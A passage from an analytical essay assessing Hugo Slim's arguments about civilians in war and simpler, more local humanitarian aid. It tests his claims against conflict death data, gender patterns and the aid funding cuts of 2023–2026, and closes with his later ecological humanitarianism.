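Using a different death count has a larger effect in the other direction. The news report *Ethiopia's forgotten war is the deadliest of the 21st century* gives the UN's estimate for Yemen as 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, including fighters and indirect deaths. With that total, the ratio of deaths to displaced people changes from 1 to 333 to about 1 to 11. Slim's ratio fairly measures how rarely civilians died violently compared with how often they fled, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of how dangerous Yemen was.

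The ratio of deaths to displaced people also doesn't show which wars are deadlier. The UN counts 11.8 million Sudanese refugees, asylum-seekers and displaced people, and the UK government reports estimates of the war's deaths that run from 20,000 to 150,000. Sudan could therefore have anywhere from 79 to 590 displaced people for each death. Slim's three examples all fall within that range, even though Mozambique's war is far smaller than Sudan's.

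A high ratio can even be good news, because it may mean that people escaped in time. El Fasher, a besieged city in Darfur, had an estimated 260,000 inhabitants before the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured it in October 2025. Only about 10,000 survivors had reached safety at nearby camps, according to the Doctors Without Borders figures in JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). Many of the others would have been better off displaced.

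### Civilian deaths since 2022

The world has become much more violent since Slim finished the book. Davies, Engström and colleagues counted 310,000 deaths in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023 (*Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups*, 2024). The total for 2025 was about 244,600 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). These figures, all from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, exclude deaths from disease and starvation, as Our World in Data notes in *Deaths in armed conflicts* (2026).

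About 76,500 of the deaths in 2025 came from what Uppsala calls one-sided violence, in which an organised group attacks civilians. That is the highest number since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, mainly because of the attack on El Fasher. The Associated Press' *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) reports that, according to the UN, the attackers killed more than 6,000 people there in three days. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, uses the Uppsala data and puts the death toll in the tens of thousands.

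The UN's worldwide count of civilian deaths is best read as a minimum, because it includes only deaths the UN can document. The UN recorded just over 37,000 in 2025 and described this as the first decline after three years of increases. About 11,000 of those deaths were in Sudan, where Uppsala's figure must be several times higher. The reported decline is weak evidence of a trend, because the worst killing that year happened in a city that investigators could hardly enter.

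Explosive weapons also harm many more civilians than they did in the year Slim chose. AOAV's *Explosive Violence Monitor 2025* (2026) recorded 45,362 civilian deaths and injuries, four times that year's number. Humanity & Inclusion's *Explosive Weapons Killed More Than 22,600 Civilians in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026) reports that a separate monitoring project counted 28,600 civilians killed by such weapons in 2024 and 22,600 in 2025. Even the 2024 worldwide total is lower than the number killed in Hamburg.

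The war in Ukraine supports Slim's point about combatants. In 2025, Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths in that war, while the UN documented just over 2,500 civilians killed in Ukraine. In Gaza, by contrast, the health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, and the share who were fighters is disputed. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025), in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*, warn that such shares are especially uncertain where artillery and aircraft strike cities.

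Slim's comparison with the twentieth century still holds because the world wars were so much worse. "More than ever" is still false if "ever" includes the 1940s. But an agency could truthfully call 2025 the worst year in three decades for the deliberate killing of civilians, and Slim's book is no longer a good reason to doubt it. His description of low death tolls is out of date, but his explanation for them has held up better. He attributed them to small wars and generous aid, and deaths have risen as wars have grown, while aid has since shrunk.

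Slim's complaint about exaggeration is only partly right. The Ghent team's revision shows that alarming projections can be far too high, but the Khartoum study found many more deaths than earlier counts had. People who count war deaths one by one usually miss some.

### The forgotten men

Slim argues that agencies have overlooked men by treating women and girls as the typical victims. Both sexes face bombing, hunger and flight, but men are more likely to be conscripted, detained or summarily executed, while women are more likely to suffer sexual violence or forced marriage and also risk dying in childbirth. He draws on the feminist scholar Charli Carpenter, who argues that the usual publicity also wrongs women by presenting them as helpless.

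The figures support him on violence. Men made up about 40 per cent of the civilian casualties that the UN recorded in 2025, and women about 18 per cent. The Gaza health ministry counted 2,615 people who died trying to collect aid between May and October of that year, and most of the dead were young men and boys. In South Sudan, too, most of those killed were adult males, according to LSHTM's *Estimates of crisis-attributable mortality in South Sudan, December 2013-April 2018*, though that count includes fighters. In Tigray, men died at about twice the rate of women. McGowan and colleagues think the gap would have been larger if the campaign had been aimed mainly at men, and they infer that the killing of women and older people was widespread.

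Slim also says that the priority for women and girls is sometimes "more ideological than impartial". Death rates can't establish that, because aid goes to survivors. In Gaza, according to the UN, 16,000 women have lost their husbands, and some 57,000 households headed by women have become more vulnerable. An agency that gives most of its food to such households may simply be responding to need. The criticism that men are neglected is more convincing when applied to protection work. Ukraine has barred most men of fighting age from leaving the country since 2022, and few humanitarians have drawn much attention to it.

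### Survivors, supporters and digital civilians

Slim begins his positive account by observing that aid agencies help only "some of the people, some of the time". Civilians survive mostly by their own efforts. Some of these are exceptional, such as fleeing, resisting or building something new, but most are routine: avoiding a dangerous checkpoint, pretending loyalty to whoever controls the street, bargaining with officials, getting onto an aid list. In Sudan, neighbourhood volunteers have run kitchens and clinics in places international agencies could not reach.

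Civilians also often support one side in a war. Slim cites research by Benjamin Valentino which found that civilians who feel more threatened generally become more willing to accept extreme force, including against enemy civilians. He doubts that public support for restraint will survive a war with higher stakes. This is one of the better ideas in the book, and it is uncomfortable for humanitarians because the civilians they protect may want the other side's civilians bombed.

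Slim's "digital civilian" has a phone, an online life and personal data held by governments and aid agencies. The phone brings news of relatives and, increasingly, cash. It can also carry disinformation and hate speech or reveal its owner's location to an attacker. Agencies that hold personal data can lose it, as the ICRC did when hackers broke into its systems in early 2022.

The number of such civilians depends on the war. Slim reports that 60 per cent of people in Yemen used a mobile phone but only 27 per cent used the internet, and in Ethiopia the shares were 41 and 19 per cent. For many people in those wars, the main digital danger was having no connection. During the Tigray war, frequent telephone and internet shutdowns hid the killing from the outside world, which is partly why McGowan and colleagues had to survey the diaspora.

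Governments have begun to respond to the dangers Slim listed. In *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, Rodenhauser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, describes a resolution in which states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement committed to protecting civilians from malicious digital activity in war. The resolution also encouraged work on a digital emblem, an online counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof. Nearly 160 technology companies have pledged to support the emblem. However, the resolution isn't a treaty, and an emblem will deter only attackers who want to obey the law.

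The ICRC has also had to address civilians who take part in war digitally, and in 2025 it published a report with the Geneva Academy on their involvement in cyber operations and other digital activities. The UN describes civilians who supply targeting data, operate drones or jam communications. A person who photographs a tank and sends its position to an army may lose legal protection from attack while doing so, probably without knowing it. Slim noticed that millions of people take part in war through their phones, but he treats the digital civilian mainly as someone who needs protecting.

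### Pattison against Green

Pattison finds the part on civilians the most enlightening in the book. He values its attention to the social damage of war and to what civilians do for themselves, and sees the same resourcefulness in the Ukrainians who blocked roads with their bodies in 2022. Green thinks it is the weakest part. He praises the statistics but says Slim divides the world into civilians and aid agencies and has little to say about politics, public authority, faith organisations, diasporas or violence led by civilians. He wonders whether Slim had already said what he had to say about civilians in an earlier book, *Killing Civilians*.

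Pattison and Green are judging different things, and both have a point. Pattison is right that the shift in emphasis from death to survival is valuable, and it doesn't depend on the disputed numbers. The omissions Green identifies vary in importance. Churches, mosques and relatives abroad who send money also help people survive without international agencies, so including them would have strengthened Slim's argument.

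Slim draws on Valentino's research to discuss civilians who approve of violence, but he says too little about those who commit it, which is a more damaging gap. If civilians are capable agents, some will use that capacity to inform on neighbours, join mobs or seize land, as settlers have done in the West Bank.

Public authority matters most. Whether a family can flee, reach a clinic or get onto an aid list usually depends on an official, a militia commander or a local chief. Most of the everyday tactics that Slim himself lists are ways to handle such people. In El Fasher the besieging force decided who could leave, and the inhabitants could do little about it, however resourceful they were.

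## The plan for simpler and more national aid

Because civilians survive mostly by their own efforts, Slim wants aid agencies to do fewer things for them, at lower cost, and leave much of the work to organisations in the affected countries. He argues against "big aid", his term for the Western-funded system dominated by a few large international agencies.

### How aid became big

According to ELAC's *Humanitarians*, which summarises this part of the book, the system's annual budget rose from $5.9 billion in 2000 to $30.9 billion in 2021, a fivefold rise, or roughly threefold after inflation if the figures are in current dollars. Most of the money came from Western governments, and most went to large agencies. Pearson and Rieger (2026) report in *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors*, a study for the think tank ODI Global, that the UN system consistently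 received more than 60 per cent.

The agencies' aims grew with their budgets. Dunant wanted medical care, food, water and contact with relatives. In the past twenty years agencies have added protection, mental health, education, climate adaptation and accountability, each with its own specialists and standards. They also stay longer, and many are in their second or third decade in Afghanistan or Congo, where they in effect run welfare services. Slim blames this growth partly on bureaucracy, since staff with time and money find more needs to meet, and partly on a liberal wish "to right every wrong and meet every conceivable human need".

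That explanation is incomplete. Alice Obrecht interviewed Slim for *Principles for prioritising & allocating humanitarian needs* (2025), a podcast by ALNAP, a network that studies aid agencies' performance. She pointed out that refugees in long exile themselves ask for education and work, and that much of the paperwork followed donors' demands and the failures of aid after the Rwandan genocide. Slim largely agreed, and mentioned agencies' efforts to prevent sexual abuse by their own staff, but he insisted that the sector also had plenty of "bullshit jobs".

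Slim credits the system with saving or supporting hundreds of millions of people, and Green quotes him calling it "an extraordinary ethical and operational achievement". But Slim also criticizes it as a Western club. Rich Western states pay for it and shape its policy, while its main coordinating body, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, makes policy for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America without involving them. China, Russia and India keep their distance. Slim also thinks the system has a colonial manner. He describes a highly paid "expatocracy" living apart in team houses, and decades of photographs in which white experts save black and brown people.

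### Local organisations, separate systems and cash

The first change Slim wants is to the role of international agencies. He compares them now to companies that serve millions of individual customers, and would turn them into investors that choose and fund local organisations and let those organisations deal with the public. He sees this as a matter of self-determination, but he also thinks agencies become rigid and poor value for money as they keep growing.

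At the global level, Slim proposes a "system of systems". Chinese, Indian, Russian, African and Western aid would remain separate but cooperate, in a process more like the UN climate conferences than the Inter-Agency Standing Committee. He argues on geopolitical grounds that Western agencies will never have reliable access to large parts of the world, and so should stop trying to extend their own system everywhere.

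Simple aid means cash and small grants, along with support for the clinics, schools and power supplies that people already use. Agencies would spend less on assessing each household and let people decide what they need. Slim was following a trend, as cash had grown from 1 per cent of humanitarian aid in 2004 to 18 per cent in 2019.

Slim argues that big war and climate emergencies make the plan urgent because either would put many more people in need at once. Elaborate programmes cannot expand fast enough, and cheaper aid would reach more people for the same money. In a war between great powers, governments would also be unlikely to let agencies funded by their enemies move freely, but local organisations would already be inside the territory.

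Preparation for big war has reduced aid budgets before such a war has itself affected aid. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence. This strengthens Slim's case for cheap aid, but it also leaves agencies with less to invest in the local organisations he wants to build up.

### Aid that takes sides

A neutral agency has to ask all the warring parties for permission to work, and any of them can refuse. In a passage that van Dijk quotes in Just Security, Slim writes that if neutral access "is routinely imperfect and inadequate", there is "a moral imperative to try other forms of aid".

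Slim went further in September 2022 with *Humanitarian resistance*, a paper for the Humanitarian Practice Network. It is about groups in Ukraine, Myanmar and elsewhere that rescue and feed people while working for one side's victory. "They are not neutral but they are humanitarian," he writes, and he says they often reach people faster than neutral agencies. He wants Western governments to fund these groups.

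The laws of war give aid groups more freedom to support one side than many aid workers assume. The Geneva Conventions allow an "impartial humanitarian body" to offer its services in a civil war, and impartiality means helping people according to need alone. A group that wants one side to win can still treat the other side's wounded, though it may not do so under pressure.

Van Dijk applies Slim's argument to Ukraine. Russia was deporting civilians, blocking aid to besieged cities and, he says, using the ICRC's presence strategically. He concludes that humanitarians should denounce atrocities much earlier and sometimes deliver aid without the warring parties' consent. He still thinks basic forms of ICRC neutrality are worth defending at times, but not as the first priority.

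The ICRC defends neutrality on practical grounds. It needs to talk to both sides to visit prisoners of war, pass messages to their families and arrange exchanges. Red Cross vehicles carried hostages out of Gaza during the truces of 2023 and 2025, which no organisation allied with either side could easily have done. The results are often poor. Russia has let the ICRC see only some of its Ukrainian prisoners, though Ukrainian volunteers would not have seen any of them.

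Slim's reasoning therefore works for some tasks but not others. Partisan volunteers can evacuate a town that their own side holds, and may well do so better than a foreign agency. They can't replace a neutral body where the enemy controls the people in need. Slim's paper also acknowledges the worry that soldiers may confuse neutral staff with partisan ones. Funders could reduce that risk by keeping the two kinds of organisation visibly separate, which is a better answer than asking the ICRC to take sides.

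### Pattison's objections

Pattison finds this part of the book the least persuasive. He thinks stripped-down aid would overlook serious injustices to women and LGBT people, lack proper accountability, and stall over political disputes about where to act. He acknowledges that Slim personally supports gender equality and LGBT rights. Slim argues that humanitarian aid may have to leave such goals to others, partly because many governments see them as interference.

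A reader of Slim's ICRC post similarly asked whether simple aid through local networks might entrench the exclusion of some groups. Slim's short answer was yes. He expected "group bias" and a preference for wide coverage over individual needs. But he argued that the present system is no better, because it already fails to reach some people and favours those with priority labels such as "refugee". He added that money spent on specialists who study diverse needs could have helped more people. He asked for oversight to correct bias and for everyone to have access to essential services, and left the details of programming to others.

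This partly answers Pattison's point about women and LGBT people, since elaborate aid also excludes people and its cost leaves others without help. But Pattison also worries about injustice itself, and equal access to a clinic does not change a law that keeps girls out of school. Afghanistan is a hard case for both men. In December 2022 the Taliban banned Afghan women from working for aid organisations, so aid through national institutions there risks accepting the exclusion of women. However, international agencies had not prevented the ban despite their gender programmes.

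Slim's reply on accountability is weak. He asks for oversight without saying who would provide it or how it would survive the removal of so many staff and rules. The CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026) found that community engagement and safeguarding, which includes preventing abuse by aid workers, were among the first functions agencies cut when money ran short. This supports Pattison, but the report also gives Slim some support, since it found that the growing number of standards had not consistently changed behaviour.

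The reply does not address political disputes. Slim could say that a system of systems needs less agreement than Pattison assumes, because China or India could respond in its own region without waiting for the West. The existing system stalls too, as it did in July 2023, when a Russian veto ended the UN's authorisation to bring aid into north-west Syria from Turkey. The more serious problem is that the regional power may itself be attacking people or ruling them by force. In occupied parts of Ukraine, Russia has increasingly made health care and pensions depend on taking a Russian passport. It would not help people there if other systems treated a Russian humanitarian system as a legitimate partner.

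### What the cuts changed

The aid system has shrunk since 2023 far faster than anyone would have planned. Funding fell from $47 billion in 2023 to $33 billion in 2025, according to a speech by ALNAP's director in UN Transcripts' *Evidence in an Era of Change* (2026). Thirteen of the twenty largest donors were already cutting in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The United States then cut its funding by 55 per cent and Germany by 36 per cent. Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary of the report behind the speech, calls the 2025 total the lowest in a decade. That total still looks higher than Slim's figure for 2021, so the two series are evidently not comparable.

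UN appeals raised $16.6 billion in 2025, only 35 per cent of what they sought. The 2026 appeal was 45 per cent funded by December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The share rose because the UN had asked for much less, $33 billion, and the amount raised was about $15 billion, less than in 2025.

The UN had also narrowed its aims, as Slim recommended. Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need but targeted 135 million, and gave priority to 87 million of them. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that aid reached 95 million people in 2026, while 31 million with severe needs received none. The 2027 plan aims to help 148 million. Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reports that the UN refugee agency,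 one of the largest agencies Slim criticises, had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026, and cut its request for 2027 to $7.1 billion.

Slim wanted simpler aid so that agencies could reach more people. So far, they have fewer resources and are leaving more people out. Cash aid has not made up the difference. Spending on it peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, though by less than other aid, so its share of aid is still around 20 per cent, barely above the 2019 figure.

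The clearest test of localisation, the transfer of money and decisions to national and local organisations, is how much funding reaches them. In the 2016 Grand Bargain agreement, donors and agencies promised local and national responders at least 25 per cent of funding, as directly as possible. Pearson and Rieger traced 10.8 per cent to them in 2023 and 9.5 per cent in 2024, including money that passed through other agencies. ALNAP's partial figure for 2025 is 8.7 per cent. These data omit some payments. For example, a group of international charities said they had passed on $717 million in 2024, and almost none of it appears in public records. Even if the researchers missed all of this money, adding it would raise the 2024 share to only about 11 per cent.

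Even these figures make the system look better than it is by Slim's standards, because "local and national" includes governments. Saudi Arabia was the second-largest provider of such funding between 2022 and 2024, with $1.9 billion. More than half of this went to the government of Yemen, on whose side Saudi Arabia had fought in the country's war. This is non-Western money going to a national institution, as Slim recommends, but it is hard to separate from support for an ally.

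Gulf donors now provide about 17 per cent of all humanitarian funding, and the share of the four largest traditional donors fell from 61 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025. The money comes from a wider range of countries, but mainly because the biggest donors cut their funding. ALNAP's director describes the result as more fragmented. Donors show little sign of the cooperation that would turn them into Slim's system of systems.

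### Why less money did not mean more local aid

In February 2025, as the United States dismantled its aid agency, Slim told ALNAP that the crash in aid was causing death and suffering, but he also saw an opportunity and hoped agencies would rebuild with hundreds of headquarters staff instead of thousands, and with more national organisations. He expected the new American programme to favour urgent relief and faith-based charities.

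The aims of making aid simpler and making it more national conflict. Pearson and Rieger note that many donors prefer to fund international agencies partly because managing many small grants takes a lot of administration. A government office with few staff can fund the UN far more easily than hundreds of village organisations. Direct American funding for local and national groups fell from around $50 million a year to $5.4 million in 2025.

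UN-managed funds for individual countries looked like a way around this. They collect money from several donors and divide it locally, and in 2025 they gave 46 per cent of it to local and national groups. The UN's aid chief, Tom Fletcher, wants that share to reach 70 per cent. The United States then contributed $2 billion to these funds. By July 2026, the UN agencies' share had risen sharply and direct funding for local charities had fallen sharply, Usher (2026) reports in *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion's share of humanitarian pooled funds*. The UN promised to do better in the next round.

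Fletcher has adopted much of Slim's language. In 2025 he promised aid that would be "locally led and globally supported", a phrase that IDS's *The Humanitarian Reset Phase 2* (2025) examines. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees momentum towards letting local organisations lead the groups that coordinate aid, which UN agencies often lead automatically. But D+C, a German development magazine, found that most parts of the reform had yet to produce concrete results. Kattakuzhy, Barter and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond the reset*, dismissed the whole approach as "ill-conceived and reductionist". ALNAP's director said a year later that the sector was "shrinking into a smaller version of itself".

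Sudan offers the best evidence both for Slim's confidence in local people and against the idea that cuts will help them. Many of its neighbourhood volunteers belong to the Emergency Response Rooms, a network with roots in the committees that had opposed military rule. Local and national groups received only about 6 per cent of humanitarian funding for Sudan between 2022 and 2024. When Washington froze aid in early 2025, more than 1,100 of the volunteers' kitchens closed, organisers told the BBC. The volunteers needed little bureaucracy, but they relied for much of their money on the same donors as other aid groups.

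In Ukraine the local share was higher, about 11 per cent. Foreign donors also gave the Ukrainian government more than $13 billion a year in other aid, largely outside the humanitarian system. Such money can help a state keep paying pensions and running hospitals, which is close to what Slim means by supporting national institutions. But few governments at war have an administration or allies like Ukraine's, and in Sudan the state is a warring party.

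More money does not guarantee localisation either. A representative of Palestinian charities quoted in ICVA's *ALNAP launch event sessions of the Global Humanitarian Assistance (GHA) 2026 Report* (2026) complained that international organisations had undermined local work as funding for Palestine increased. James Darcy, who synthesised ten years of aid evaluations, argues that localisation needs investment and is "not just a way of saving money". So far, the cuts have mainly reduced aid rather than localised it. Few donors protected local organisations while cutting everything else, as the shift Slim wanted would have required.

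### From simple aid to saving nature

Slim's later work first argued for choosing whom to help. In the 2024 part of the ALNAP podcast, he proposed that aid prioritize health, social needs, people's ability to survive, and the systems that support them. He also defended giving priority to people who are geographically or emotionally close, so China might do more for Pakistan, and Saudi Arabia for its own region. He insisted that this did not abolish duties to strangers, and he wanted the UN to bring the different systems together around universal values.

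Closeness to a war, however, is a doubtful guide to who will help. Neighbours often have interests in the war, as Saudi Arabia did in Yemen. UN experts have found credible accusations that the United Arab Emirates, also a major aid donor, armed the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, which it denies.

Slim then turned to the climate, most fully in his book *Humanitarianism 2.0* (2026), which extends the principle of humanity to the protection of nature. In *Hugo Slim on the Need for Ecological Humanitarianism* (2026), an interview with the Berlin think tank GPPi, he said that aid should always aim "to save people and nature together". Because people depend on water, soil, crops and animals, he would merge humanitarian and environmental organisations and have them assess the needs of all life across a landscape. His revised principle of impartiality covers human beings "and other members of the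 earth community".

In *Solferino 21*, published in 2022, Slim listed climate adaptation among the specialisms that had made aid too complicated, and told humanitarians to limit their ambition. By 2026 he was asking them to help save ecosystems as well as people, with ecologists on their teams, which is in tension with his earlier advice. He also qualified his enthusiasm for cash, saying that no grant can give people the means of survival unless nature is safe and productive.

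Ecological aid could still be simple in Slim's sense, because an agency that restores a river or a pasture helps everyone who depends on it without assessing each household. But it would compete with food and medicine for money. Slim recognised this in 2024, when he described preparing communities for future disasters as one of the big trade-offs ahead. The agencies facing that choice could not pay for all the urgent aid they had planned in 2026.
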